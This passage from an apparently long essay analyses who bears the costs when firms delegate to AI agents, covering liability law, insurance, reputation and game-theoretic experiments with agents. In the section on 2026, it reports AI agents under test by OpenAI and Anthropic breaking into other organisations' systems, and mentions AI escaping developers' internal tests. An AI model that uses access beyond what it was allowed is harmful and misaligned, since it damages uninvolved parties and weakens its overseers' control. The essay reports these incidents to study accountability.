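The rules of the race experiment made players bear their own losses. Real companies also cause losses to other people, and they usually pay for these only if a court orders them to or customers leave. The share of the losses that the delegator bears (k) therefore depends heavily on courts, insurers and customers.

If an insurer's agents pay false claims, the insurer's share of the loss is close to 1 without any lawsuit. Who pays is less clear when the agents injure a stranger, mislead a customer or break into another company's computers.

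### When the harm is larger than the company

Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that lawsuits deter people less when they can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the threat of a lawsuit is no stronger than if the harm had been $30,000. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

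Suppose a company that manages blocks of flats lets an AI agent run the boilers and stops checking its decisions. Each year there is now a 2% chance of an explosion that would cost the tenants 500 (in millions), so the expected cost is 10. The company has assets of 100, and after an explosion there is a 60% chance that a court would find it liable. Leaving aside any damage to the company itself, its internalised share is roughly the chance of liability multiplied by the part of the harm it can pay for:

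k = 0.6 × 100/500 = 0.12

The company expects to pay only 1.2 for a risk that costs its tenants 10. If checking the agent costs 6 and would prevent the explosion, the company has no financial reason to check, even if it has no competitors. If courts always held it liable, its share of the tenants' loss would still rise only to 0.2. That share would have to reach 0.6 for the company to recover the cost of checking.

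The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)H is smallest. But under strict liability, a company that cares only about its average profit minimises x + p(x)A, so it spends too little on care when A is well below H.

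*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) gives the example of an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose AI could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from Ramakrishnan's figures. All costs are in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
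|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would leave society about $1.6 billion better off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence in such cases because a careful developer can avoid liability altogether. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend 50 and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the 60 it expects to lose with the basic programme.

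However, setting the standard too high would reduce care. If courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost the developer 200, so it would do better to keep the basic programme and risk losing everything it owns. With these figures, the comprehensive programme would become the developer's cheapest choice only if it had assets of about $30 billion under negligence, or about $37.5 billion under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that companies with few enough assets are careless under both rules, and that they start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

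A company that has already caused a disaster has even less to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that an AI developer awaiting a ruinous judgment might take further risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. If the first judgment has a 60% chance of taking everything the company has, there is only a 40% chance that the company will have assets left to lose over a second disaster.

### What insurance changes

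Insurance could close the gap between a company's assets and the harm it might do, but a company in this position has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's first example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the buyer could not have paid for itself. For the company with the boilers, full cover at a fair price would cost 6 a year, while it expects to lose only 1.2 without insurance. Only a company that strongly disliked risk would consider buying cover on these terms, and even that company might refuse if its assets were low.

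Even if the company does buy insurance, its incentive to check the boilers depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

| Insurance | Extra cost to the company if it stops checking | Internalised share | What the tenants get if they win in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.12 | 100 |
| Full cover, cheaper for companies that check | 6 | 0.6 | 500 |
| Full cover, same premium for all | 0 | 0 | 500 |

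When every company pays the same premium, tenants receive full compensation but companies no longer have any reason to be careful. If many stop checking, the insurer must eventually raise the premium for all of them. Careful companies then pay for the failures of careless ones, and this kind of spillover onto rivals can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

Shavell expected insurers to reward precautions that they could easily verify, such as safety devices, but not behaviour that was hard to observe, such as how well a nuclear operator trains its staff. Human review of AI is probably hard to observe too, because an insurer would struggle to find out whether an employee reads the agent's decisions before approving them.

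Shavell (2005) analysed rules that require companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they take on a dangerous activity. Requiring insurance works only if someone is willing to sell it, and some insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

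An exclusion can make a company more or less careful, depending on how the insurer set the old premium. If the boiler company paid the same premium with or without checks, losing the policy would raise its internalised share from 0 to 0.12. If the premium depended on the checks, losing the policy would lower the share from 0.6 to 0.12. The tenants lose in both cases, because without the policy they can recover at most 100 of the 500 they are owed.

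### The law in December 2026

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made a delegator pay. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

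In that dispute, the airline had to cover the customer's full loss. But few people would go to a tribunal over the C$650 awarded in damages. If a chatbot misled 1,000 customers, each lost that amount, and ten of them complained successfully, the airline would pay only about 1% of the harm. Liability can therefore fail when losses are very small, because the victims don't sue, as well as when they are very large.

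Other courts might not reach the same result. Ramakrishnan considers an AI customer-service agent that malfunctions and makes an offer on a small business's behalf. If a customer accepts the offer and loses money by relying on it, he thinks neither contract law nor agency law seems to make the business liable. The developer currently has no duty to prevent such losses either, though he suggests that perhaps it should have one.

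Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that delegate to AI as well as those that build it. It came from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's bill AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025 (Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. The law also doesn't give victims new grounds to sue. It raises the chance of liability only where a court might otherwise have accepted the autonomy defence.

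The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes larger changes, extending strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, an error that the EU corrected in May 2026.) Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules.

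Several provisions make it easier for victims to win a case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove what went wrong, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. The defendant may try to disprove any of these presumptions. It may also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It cannot use a contract with the victim to limit its liability.

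But the directive mainly makes manufacturers pay, and a delegator often buys its AI from someone else. If the boiler company bought its agent, the developer is liable for a defect even if the accident went unnoticed because the boiler company dropped its checks. National law may still make the boiler company pay for its own carelessness. A delegator counts as a manufacturer if it develops the AI for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service. The directive could therefore give an insurer that builds its own agents more reason to be careful than an insurer that rents them.

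The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. The next table applies its rules to several possible victims.

| Harm caused by defective AI | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A boiler explosion injures a tenant | Yes |
| The explosion destroys the tenant's furniture | Yes |
| A faulty program erases a family's photographs | Yes |
| An insurer's agent refuses a valid claim, and the policyholder loses money | No, because the loss does not result from injury, damaged property or lost data |
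| The explosion ruins a shop's stock | No, because the shop uses the stock only for business |
| An agent damages another company's database | No, because only people can claim and the data are professional |

The directive thus gives rivals no claim for their own losses and outsiders no claim for purely financial losses. If the liable company is insolvent, the directive lets member states compensate victims through special schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money. These schemes help victims but do not make the company more careful.

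National governments have been slow to put these rules into law. According to Baird (2026), three member states had finished by September 2026 and twelve more had published drafts. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government had indicated it would be on time.

A second European law might have done more to make delegators pay. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by someone's fault, including the fault of a company that only uses AI. In February 2025, the Commission said it would probably abandon the proposal because it foresaw no agreement (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws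 Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Liability for careless use of AI is therefore still mostly left to each country. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes proving such liability under traditional law as complex and case-by-case.

Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products under strict liability, as its Law Commission proposed in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the Commission's final report is expected in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

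### When customers can tell who is at fault

Customers can punish a company even if the law does not. Ramakrishnan quotes a review of several studies that found that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they lose. Negligence cases are especially likely to cause this damage, because the victim must investigate how the company behaved. For instance, the family of a teenager who died by suicide allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI released a chatbot too early, over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

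Reputation disciplines a delegator only if people notice the harm, learn which company caused it and can withdraw their business. Serious accidents involving self-driving cars often meet the first two conditions. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

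Cruise probably lost much more than the cost of compensating the pedestrian. Its internalised share, k, may even have been above 1, since the company lost its business as well as paying for the injury. But a regulator took the cars off the road, so the case is weak evidence for the power of reputation alone.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber settled with her family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the employee who was supposed to be watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human closest to the machine takes the blame. If a reviewer cannot prevent accidents but can still be blamed for them, keeping one may reduce the delegator's own exposure without making the system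 much safer.

When harm is spread thinly, people may not notice they have anything to complain about. A November 2023 lawsuit alleges that the American health insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to cut off elderly patients' care. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage. If the complaint's figures are right, the insurer had to reverse fewer than two of every 1,000 refusals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other refusals were probably correct more often than the appealed ones. Still, an insurer in this position keeps the money it saves by wrongly refusing care and bears almost none of the cost.

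Patients in such a system would also struggle to switch insurers. They may get their insurance through an employer, and they learn how an insurer handles serious claims only when they are ill. A competing insurer that reviewed every refusal carefully would find it hard to prove this to people choosing a policy.

### Reputation as a shared asset

Sometimes customers know that something has gone wrong but can't tell careful companies from careless ones. *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (King, Lenox and Barnett, 2002) examines this situation. If people judge an industry as a whole, its companies share a reputation much as herders share a common pasture. Each company benefits from the trust that all of them have built, and one company's failure reduces that trust for everyone.

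Suppose that dropping review saves an insurer 6 but creates an expected loss of 10 in customers' trust. If customers know which insurer is responsible for a failure, that insurer bears the whole loss, so it keeps its reviewers. If they blame both insurers equally, each insurer bears only 5 of the loss it causes and its rival bears the rest. The insurers then face a prisoner's dilemma, and both drop review even though both would be better off keeping it.

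King and colleagues discuss two broad solutions. Companies can try to protect their common reputation, for example by setting standards for one another, or they can make themselves easier to tell apart. In 1984, a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies in general. American chemical companies tried to repair that common reputation by adopting a joint safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care.

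In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox found that the programme's members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Barnett and King later found that after the programme began, an accident at one company did less damage to the others' share prices. Together, these studies suggest that an industry can repair a shared reputation without becoming much safer. The programme had no outside inspections or penalties at first, so a careless company could join and benefit from the others' good name.

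Companies can avoid this problem if customers have reliable evidence to tell them apart. An insurer could publish how often its agents wrongly refuse claims, as measured by an independent auditor. It would then gain customers if it did well and lose them if it did badly. Two insurers could also share the cost of the auditor, although the one with the worse record would have little reason to agree.

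### Who bore the costs in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was both the developer and the delegator, but the immediate victim was Hugging Face, which had done nothing to authorise the breach. OpenAI also bore some of the losses, since it later suspended part of its training. Neither an estimate of Hugging Face's losses nor any payment from OpenAI seems to be public, so outsiders can't calculate the share of the losses that OpenAI internalised.

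Hugging Face was still valuable after the breach. The AI chipmaker Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion. But the sale price doesn't show how much the breach cost, and it doesn't account for losses to anyone who relied on Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its own report on the breach in August, and two organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published independent ones. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach. Later that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the Commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The breach therefore can't have been the original cause,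 and the investigation didn't begin as an example of the effect King and colleagues would predict, in which one company's failure harms its rivals.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. Here too, the breached organisations had not chosen to run the tests. The public reports identify Anthropic as responsible but do not establish what the victims lost or whether Anthropic compensated them. The Commission's investigation covers Anthropic, but these incidents may not have prompted it.

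The law may not compensate such victims. Ramakrishnan describes a malfunctioning AI that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging or deleting anything. The company may still have to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself, but it cannot recover this expense under American tort law. A federal law against computer misuse might apply if a court treated the AI as an agent capable of breaking the law, but it is uncertain whether a court would. The EU's new directive would not help the company either, because only individuals can claim under it. California's AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but the company would first need a valid claim.

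Ramakrishnan also points out that product liability does not cover AI that escapes from a developer's internal tests, since the developer has not sold or released it. Ordinary negligence law can apply, but only if the victim has suffered a kind of loss that the law recognises. He proposes extending the duty of care to cover AI behaviour that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. A victim could then take a case of clear malfunction to a jury without first finding an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. This would help because many people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it or depend on them for access.

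However, more liability could give developers less reason to look for incidents or announce them, because they would expect to pay for every one they discover. Anthropic's breaches had begun about three months before it disclosed them. Ramakrishnan suggests making companies pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or report the harm they cause, but he doubts that changes to liability can fully solve the problem. He concludes that independent inspectors should have legal power to examine frontier developers before an accident happens.

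### The internalised share by kind of harm

The table gives a rough judgement of how much of the cost of failure falls on delegators for each kind of harm, since no single figure covers them all. The judgements are based on the law, the companies' assets and how easily victims can trace what happened.

| Kind of harm | Internalised share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents waste the delegator's own money | High, close to 1 | The loss appears in its accounts |
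| A visible accident injures someone, and the company can afford to pay | High where a regulator can also suspend the business | Victims know whom to sue, and customers know whom to avoid |
| A disaster costs far more than the company owns | Low, at most assets and insurance divided by the harm | Bankruptcy limits what victims can collect |
| Many customers each lose a little | Low | Few notice, and fewer sue |
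| Trust in a whole industry falls | Low for each company if the industry has many members | Customers can't tell the companies apart |
| People lose wages to AI that works as intended | Close to zero | Nothing has failed, so there is usually nobody to sue |
| AI breaks into another company's systems | Nobody has measured it | Losses and settlements are mostly private, and the law is unsettled |
| A company replaces human review with AI and more errors reach outsiders | Nobody has measured it | Victims rarely know whether a person checked the decision |

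The first two rows support the claim that delegators pay for their own failures, and include some of the easiest cases to observe. The third row matters most for frontier AI, where even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could cause more harm than it could pay for. The fourth row covers much of what insurers, banks and landlords might delegate, where a company could make the same mistake thousands of times and pay for only a handful.

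The last row matters most for the two insurers, and an insurer could measure it. It could let agents decide a random sample of claims without review, have employees check the decisions afterwards, and record both the total cost of the errors and the part the insurer would have paid if nobody had checked. If the errors cost policyholders and the insurer 10 in total, and the insurer would have paid only 2 of that without the check, its internalised share would be 0.2. A regulator could require this test before an insurer removed its reviewers, and could then set a charge for the 8 that the insurer would not have paid.

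## What happens when every side's AI serves it faithfully

If AI agents stopped failing, it would matter less who pays for failures. If each insurer's agents did exactly what that insurer wanted and never made a mistake, the cost of failures (L) in the payoff model would be zero. If only one insurer then dropped review, it would gain its savings plus some of its rival's customers (g + b). If both dropped it, each would gain g. This game is a deadlock, in which both firms are better off when both drop review. Aligned agents that made no mistakes would therefore end the firms' dilemma if failures were its only cause.

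Agents can also harm others by succeeding. Suppose each insurer's agents book several repair shop appointments for every damaged car to secure an early one. The insurer is happy with this because its customers get their cars back sooner, but a human reviewer would allow only one booking per car. Dropping review raises a firm's payoff by 6, but the extra bookings delay its rival's repairs and lower the rival's payoff by 8. The payoffs are T = 6, R = 0, P = −2 and S = −8, which is a prisoner's dilemma even though no agent has failed.

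Sourbut and colleagues show that even if every agent shares its delegator's preferences and always makes the best reply to the others, the only stable outcome can be arbitrarily worse for the delegators than the best possible one.

### Better bargains

Some of the best evidence for the harmony view comes from *Choose Your Agent*, in which 243 people bargained in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips and privately knew how much each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided whether to accept. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on their gains.

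Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, and players decided on every turn whether to use it. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three. The next table compares the results with those of people who played without AI in an earlier experiment. Surplus is a player's gain as a fraction of the most the whole group could have gained.

| AI help | What the AI did | People who would choose it again | Group's share of the possible gain | Average surplus of players who made every offer themselves |
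|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21% | 54% | 0.179 |
| Advisor | Suggested a move, which the player could edit | 44% | 54% | 0.162 |
| Coach | Commented on the move the player had planned | 15% | 56% | 0.191 |
| Delegate | Made the move, with no chance of a veto | 19% | 62% | 0.218 |

The delegate seems to have done best because people couldn't make its trades smaller. People tend to prefer small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Those who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of people revised an offer after getting advice from the coach. Waiting for the AI also took about 11 seconds of a 60-second turn, which left less time to consider its advice and may have made the advisor and coach look worse than they were.

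In games with the delegate, non-users did slightly better than users (0.218 against 0.201), and both did better than people in games without AI. The AI tried to maximize its own user's earnings, but it could do so only through offers another player would accept. This gives the other side of a trade a protection that the insurer whose repairs were delayed did not have. The third player has less protection, because each trade changes which chips are available later.

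These results are weaker than the averages suggest. Neither the groups' gain from the delegate nor the non-users' gain is statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. Players also chose whether to delegate, so the better bargainers may have preferred to bargain for themselves. The advisor's offers led to almost as many trades as the delegate's, of about the same value, yet non-users gained nothing in the advisor games. This suggests that skill explains part of the non-users' advantage in the delegate games. Players couldn't tell which offers came from an AI, and might have been warier if they had known.

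*Choose Your Agent* concludes that people delegated too little, which could have two explanations. If the difference between 0.218 and 0.201 is a real effect of delegating, players face a social dilemma in which delegating is the cooperative choice. Each does best by leaving delegation to the others, but everyone does better when all delegate than when nobody does. However, the study also estimates that people gain by delegating, and attributes their reluctance to a dislike of losing control. If that is right, they face a harmony game and are giving up money to stay in control. Determining which game they face would require an experiment that randomly assigns some players to delegate.

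### Committing to a plan

An agent can also help by sticking to a plan that its delegator might have abandoned. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of six. Each player started with 40 units of money and paid 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose everything.

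A group in which everyone pays 2 per round reaches the target, and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps only 4 on average. But a player whose group would reach the target anyway can keep all 40 by paying nothing, which tempts people to wait for others to pay.

Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, while others set an agent's rules themselves. They couldn't change the agent once the game started. In another version, three people played alongside three agents taken from groups that had succeeded.

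| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that participants had programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that people stop paying when they feel betrayed or fear that others will exploit them, whereas an agent carries on as planned. Participants also tended to choose generous agents. An agent that always paid 4 was more popular than a model of earlier human play had predicted, and one that never paid was less popular. However, the experiment was small. Twenty of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves. If delegation made no difference, chance alone would still give the delegating groups at least this large a lead about one time in six.

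*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found no such benefit. It put 460 people into groups of four. Groups that missed the target of 80 had only a 50% risk of losing everything. At that risk, players expect to keep 20 whether everyone contributes a fair share or nobody contributes, so a group might reasonably decide not to try. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that programmed agents reached the target (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves (84%).

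The delegators contributed in more rounds than people who played directly, so they were not more selfish. When the only possible payments were 0, 2 and 4, their groups also paid in more overall, averaging 92 in the first game against a target of 80. But totals varied widely, so some groups overshot the target while others just missed it. People who see the fund at 76 in the last round can add the missing 4, whereas an agent does so only if someone has programmed it to. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded, compared with about half of those that used agents.

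Each group then played a second game, and delegators could reprogram their agents beforehand. Delegators whose group had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose group had succeeded. People who played directly showed no such difference. Delegation may therefore make people more willing to try again after a failure, even if it makes the first attempt less precise.

An earlier model gives conditions under which commitment should outweigh such mistakes. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) simulates a population whose members play the game at 90% risk and tend to copy successful players. Those who play directly can make a mistake in any round, while those who delegate can make one only beforehand, when they choose or program an agent that then carries out its instructions perfectly.

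If each decision has a 10% chance of a mistake, someone who plays directly for ten rounds has a 65% chance of paying the wrong amount at least once. Someone who chooses a ready-made agent has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one, but the wrong agent may pay the wrong amount in every round. In the simulation, populations that delegate succeed more often than those that play directly if the chance of a mistake is below about 45% when choosing an agent, or below about 16% for each setting when programming one.

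The simulation may underestimate how well people do when they play directly, because direct players in the later experiment were good at hitting the target. In both experiments, delegation made payoffs more unequal within groups.

### Hundreds of agents with selfish instructions

In these experiments, each agent dealt with at most five other players. Many real agents will share websites, roads or booking systems with thousands of others, and won't need anyone's consent to use them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions programs that compete to download training data for large language models (LLMs). These programs were presumably collecting what their operators wanted, but they have sent so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down.

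To study such cases, Willis and colleagues asked three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) for strategies in three games. Each model described a strategy in words, then wrote it as a computer program. Half of the instructions used words such as "selfish" or "self-interested", and the other half used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". This produced 9,216 programs, which played in groups of up to 256 for 20 rounds. The programs could not communicate, and received only the number of group members that had cooperated in earlier rounds.

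- **Public goods:** Each agent keeps 1 or pays it into a fund, which doubles and is then split equally. Everyone gets 2 if all pay and 1 if nobody does. An agent that pays gets back 0.5 of its own payment in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.
- **Threshold:** Each agent keeps 1 or gives it up. If at least half of the group give it up, everyone receives 2.
- **Common resource:** Each agent takes a normal or a double share of a resource such as a forest. If all take a normal share, the resource grows back completely. If all take a double share in the first round, it is gone for good.

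A selfish instruction roughly represents a customer who tells an agent to look after only the customer's interests. The models mostly followed their instructions. When Willis and colleagues tested the programs against every possible sequence of play in a short public goods game, GPT's selfish programs cooperated 9% of the time and its prosocial ones 67%. The gap was smaller for Gemini, at 14% and 39%.

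For every model, groups tended to do worse as the share of selfish agents rose, but the size of the drop varied. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of GPT's selfish agents came close to the worst possible result. Gemini's selfish agents still did well together, because they cooperated fairly often until the final round. An agent that pursues only its own delegator's interests may therefore cooperate if it expects others to cooperate in return.

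Prosocial agents did not always do well either. In the common resource game, groups of 64 prosocial Gemini agents achieved only about half of the possible welfare. In the threshold game, prosocial agents wasted money because too many paid. The best result requires exactly half of the group to pay, which is hard to arrange without communication.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change both their model and their instructions. Each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user and could copy that user's choices. The chance of copying was 50% if they had earned the same, and at most 73% if the other user had earned far more. The next table shows average welfare after about 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0% is the worst possible and 100% is the best.

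| Game | Prosocial users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Prosocial users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In a mixed group, selfish agents usually earn more than prosocial ones, so users copy the selfish ones. Small groups offer some protection against this because a few of them will be entirely prosocial by chance and do very well. If half of all users are prosocial, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely prosocial, but practically no group of 64 will be.

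Alignment here moves the dilemma from the agents' actions to the users' instructions. Everyone would do better if all users asked for prosocial agents, and the agents would largely comply, but each user can gain by asking for a selfish one. The strategy-stealing assumption does not solve this, because copying successful rivals spreads the selfish instructions.

These simulations leave out much of what helps people cooperate, such as reputations, contracts and the ability to talk. The models were small and had little time to reason, and the simulated users cared only about earnings. Changing how strongly users respond to earnings changes the exact results, but larger groups remain more prone to bad outcomes. Two insurers that know each other are more like the groups of four, while thousands of policyholders' agents competing for appointments are more like the large groups.

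### Two firms with the same algorithm

Faithful AI can also make two firms worse off because both rely on the same system. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms hire in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining applicant.

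The algorithm is aligned with each firm because it is meant to rank the best applicants first. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly general assumptions about how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm that creates a dilemma despite being more accurate than the staff. Each firm does better by using it whatever the other firm does, but together they hire worse people than if both had relied on their staff. This happens because two firms with the same algorithm always overlook the same good applicants, while two separate teams rarely do.

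As a simplified example, suppose one outstanding applicant is worth 10 more to either firm than any other applicant. Each firm's staff have a 60% chance of recognising her, and the algorithm has an 80% chance. The two firms' staff make mistakes independently of each other and of the algorithm. If both firms recognise her, each is equally likely to hire her.

If both firms rely on their staff, at least one recognises her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), so together they gain 8.4 on average. If both use the algorithm, they recognise her 80% of the time and together gain 8. If only one firm uses the algorithm, it gains 5.6 and its rival gains 3.6. In the next table, T is the payoff to a firm when only it uses the algorithm, and the other letters are the payoffs in the other cases.

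| Algorithm's chance of recognising her | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | Chicken |
| 80% | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 90% | 6.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | Deadlock |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Above 84%, both firms gain even though they share the algorithm's mistakes, so a more accurate algorithm can get them out of the dilemma.

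Competition between AI providers could also help. If each firm used a different algorithm, each with 80% accuracy and independent mistakes, at least one firm would recognise the applicant 96% of the time and each would gain 4.8. The firms wouldn't need to agree on this, because a firm whose rival used the 80% algorithm would do better with any independent algorithm that was more than 67% accurate than with the same one. The dilemma arises because the only alternative in the example, the firm's own staff, is less accurate than that.

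Insurers could face the same problem when they look for fraud. If two insurers buy agents built on the same language model, a fraud ring that deceives one insurer's agents will probably deceive the other's. Agents from different providers would offer more protection, but only if they make different mistakes, and they may not if their models were trained on much of the same data.

### What agents can add to the game

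A faithful agent pursues what its delegator wants, so it carries any conflict between delegators into its dealings with other agents. It can improve the result only by doing something better than the delegators could. In the bargaining experiment, the AI found better trades. In the first collective-risk experiment, it may have helped by keeping to a plan.

Commitment alone would not protect the two insurers. In their original prisoner's dilemma, an insurer whose agents were committed to keeping review unconditionally would earn 0 once its rival dropped review.

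A conditional commitment works better. Suppose each insurer can have its agents sign a contract to keep review only if the other insurer signs too. If both sign, each earns 3. Otherwise, both drop review and earn 1. Signing therefore never leaves an insurer worse off than refusing, and it leaves both better off if the other signs. The contract makes cooperation safe without changing the payoffs from reviewing claims.

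Such a contract also requires that each insurer can check whether the other keeps review. Agents could make this easier, for example by giving an independent auditor a complete record of who approved each payment. Alignment matters too, because an insurer can't rely much on a promise that the other's agents might not carry out.

Contracts are harder to arrange in larger groups. With 64 insurers, a single firm could block a contract that required everyone to sign. A contract that let a few firms stay out would reward them for doing so. Even two insurers might harm their customers by having their agents make and keep an agreement to hold premiums high, much as some pricing algorithms appear to have kept other prices high.

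## What trading and pricing algorithms showed

Share traders and petrol stations handed decisions to machines years before AI agents existed, so economists can measure the effects on real prices and profits. A trading program buys and sells by narrow rules, and petrol software sets a price from data on costs, sales and competitors. Both are far simpler than current AI agents, and neither can read a contract or negotiate with a supplier. Economists can therefore use these markets to study what happens when rivals automate the same small decision, but not when agents run most of a firm.

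### How a fast trader profits from a slow one

Suppose a company's shares trade on two exchanges, and a trading firm offers to sell some for £10.00 on one of them. News arrives, and the price on the other exchange jumps to £10.02. Until the firm withdraws its old offer, anyone faster can buy at £10.00 and sell at £10.02. The slow firm loses 2p a share even though it saw the same news. Traders call this sniping. Firms that post offers expect to be sniped sometimes, so they widen the spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, which costs ordinary investors money.

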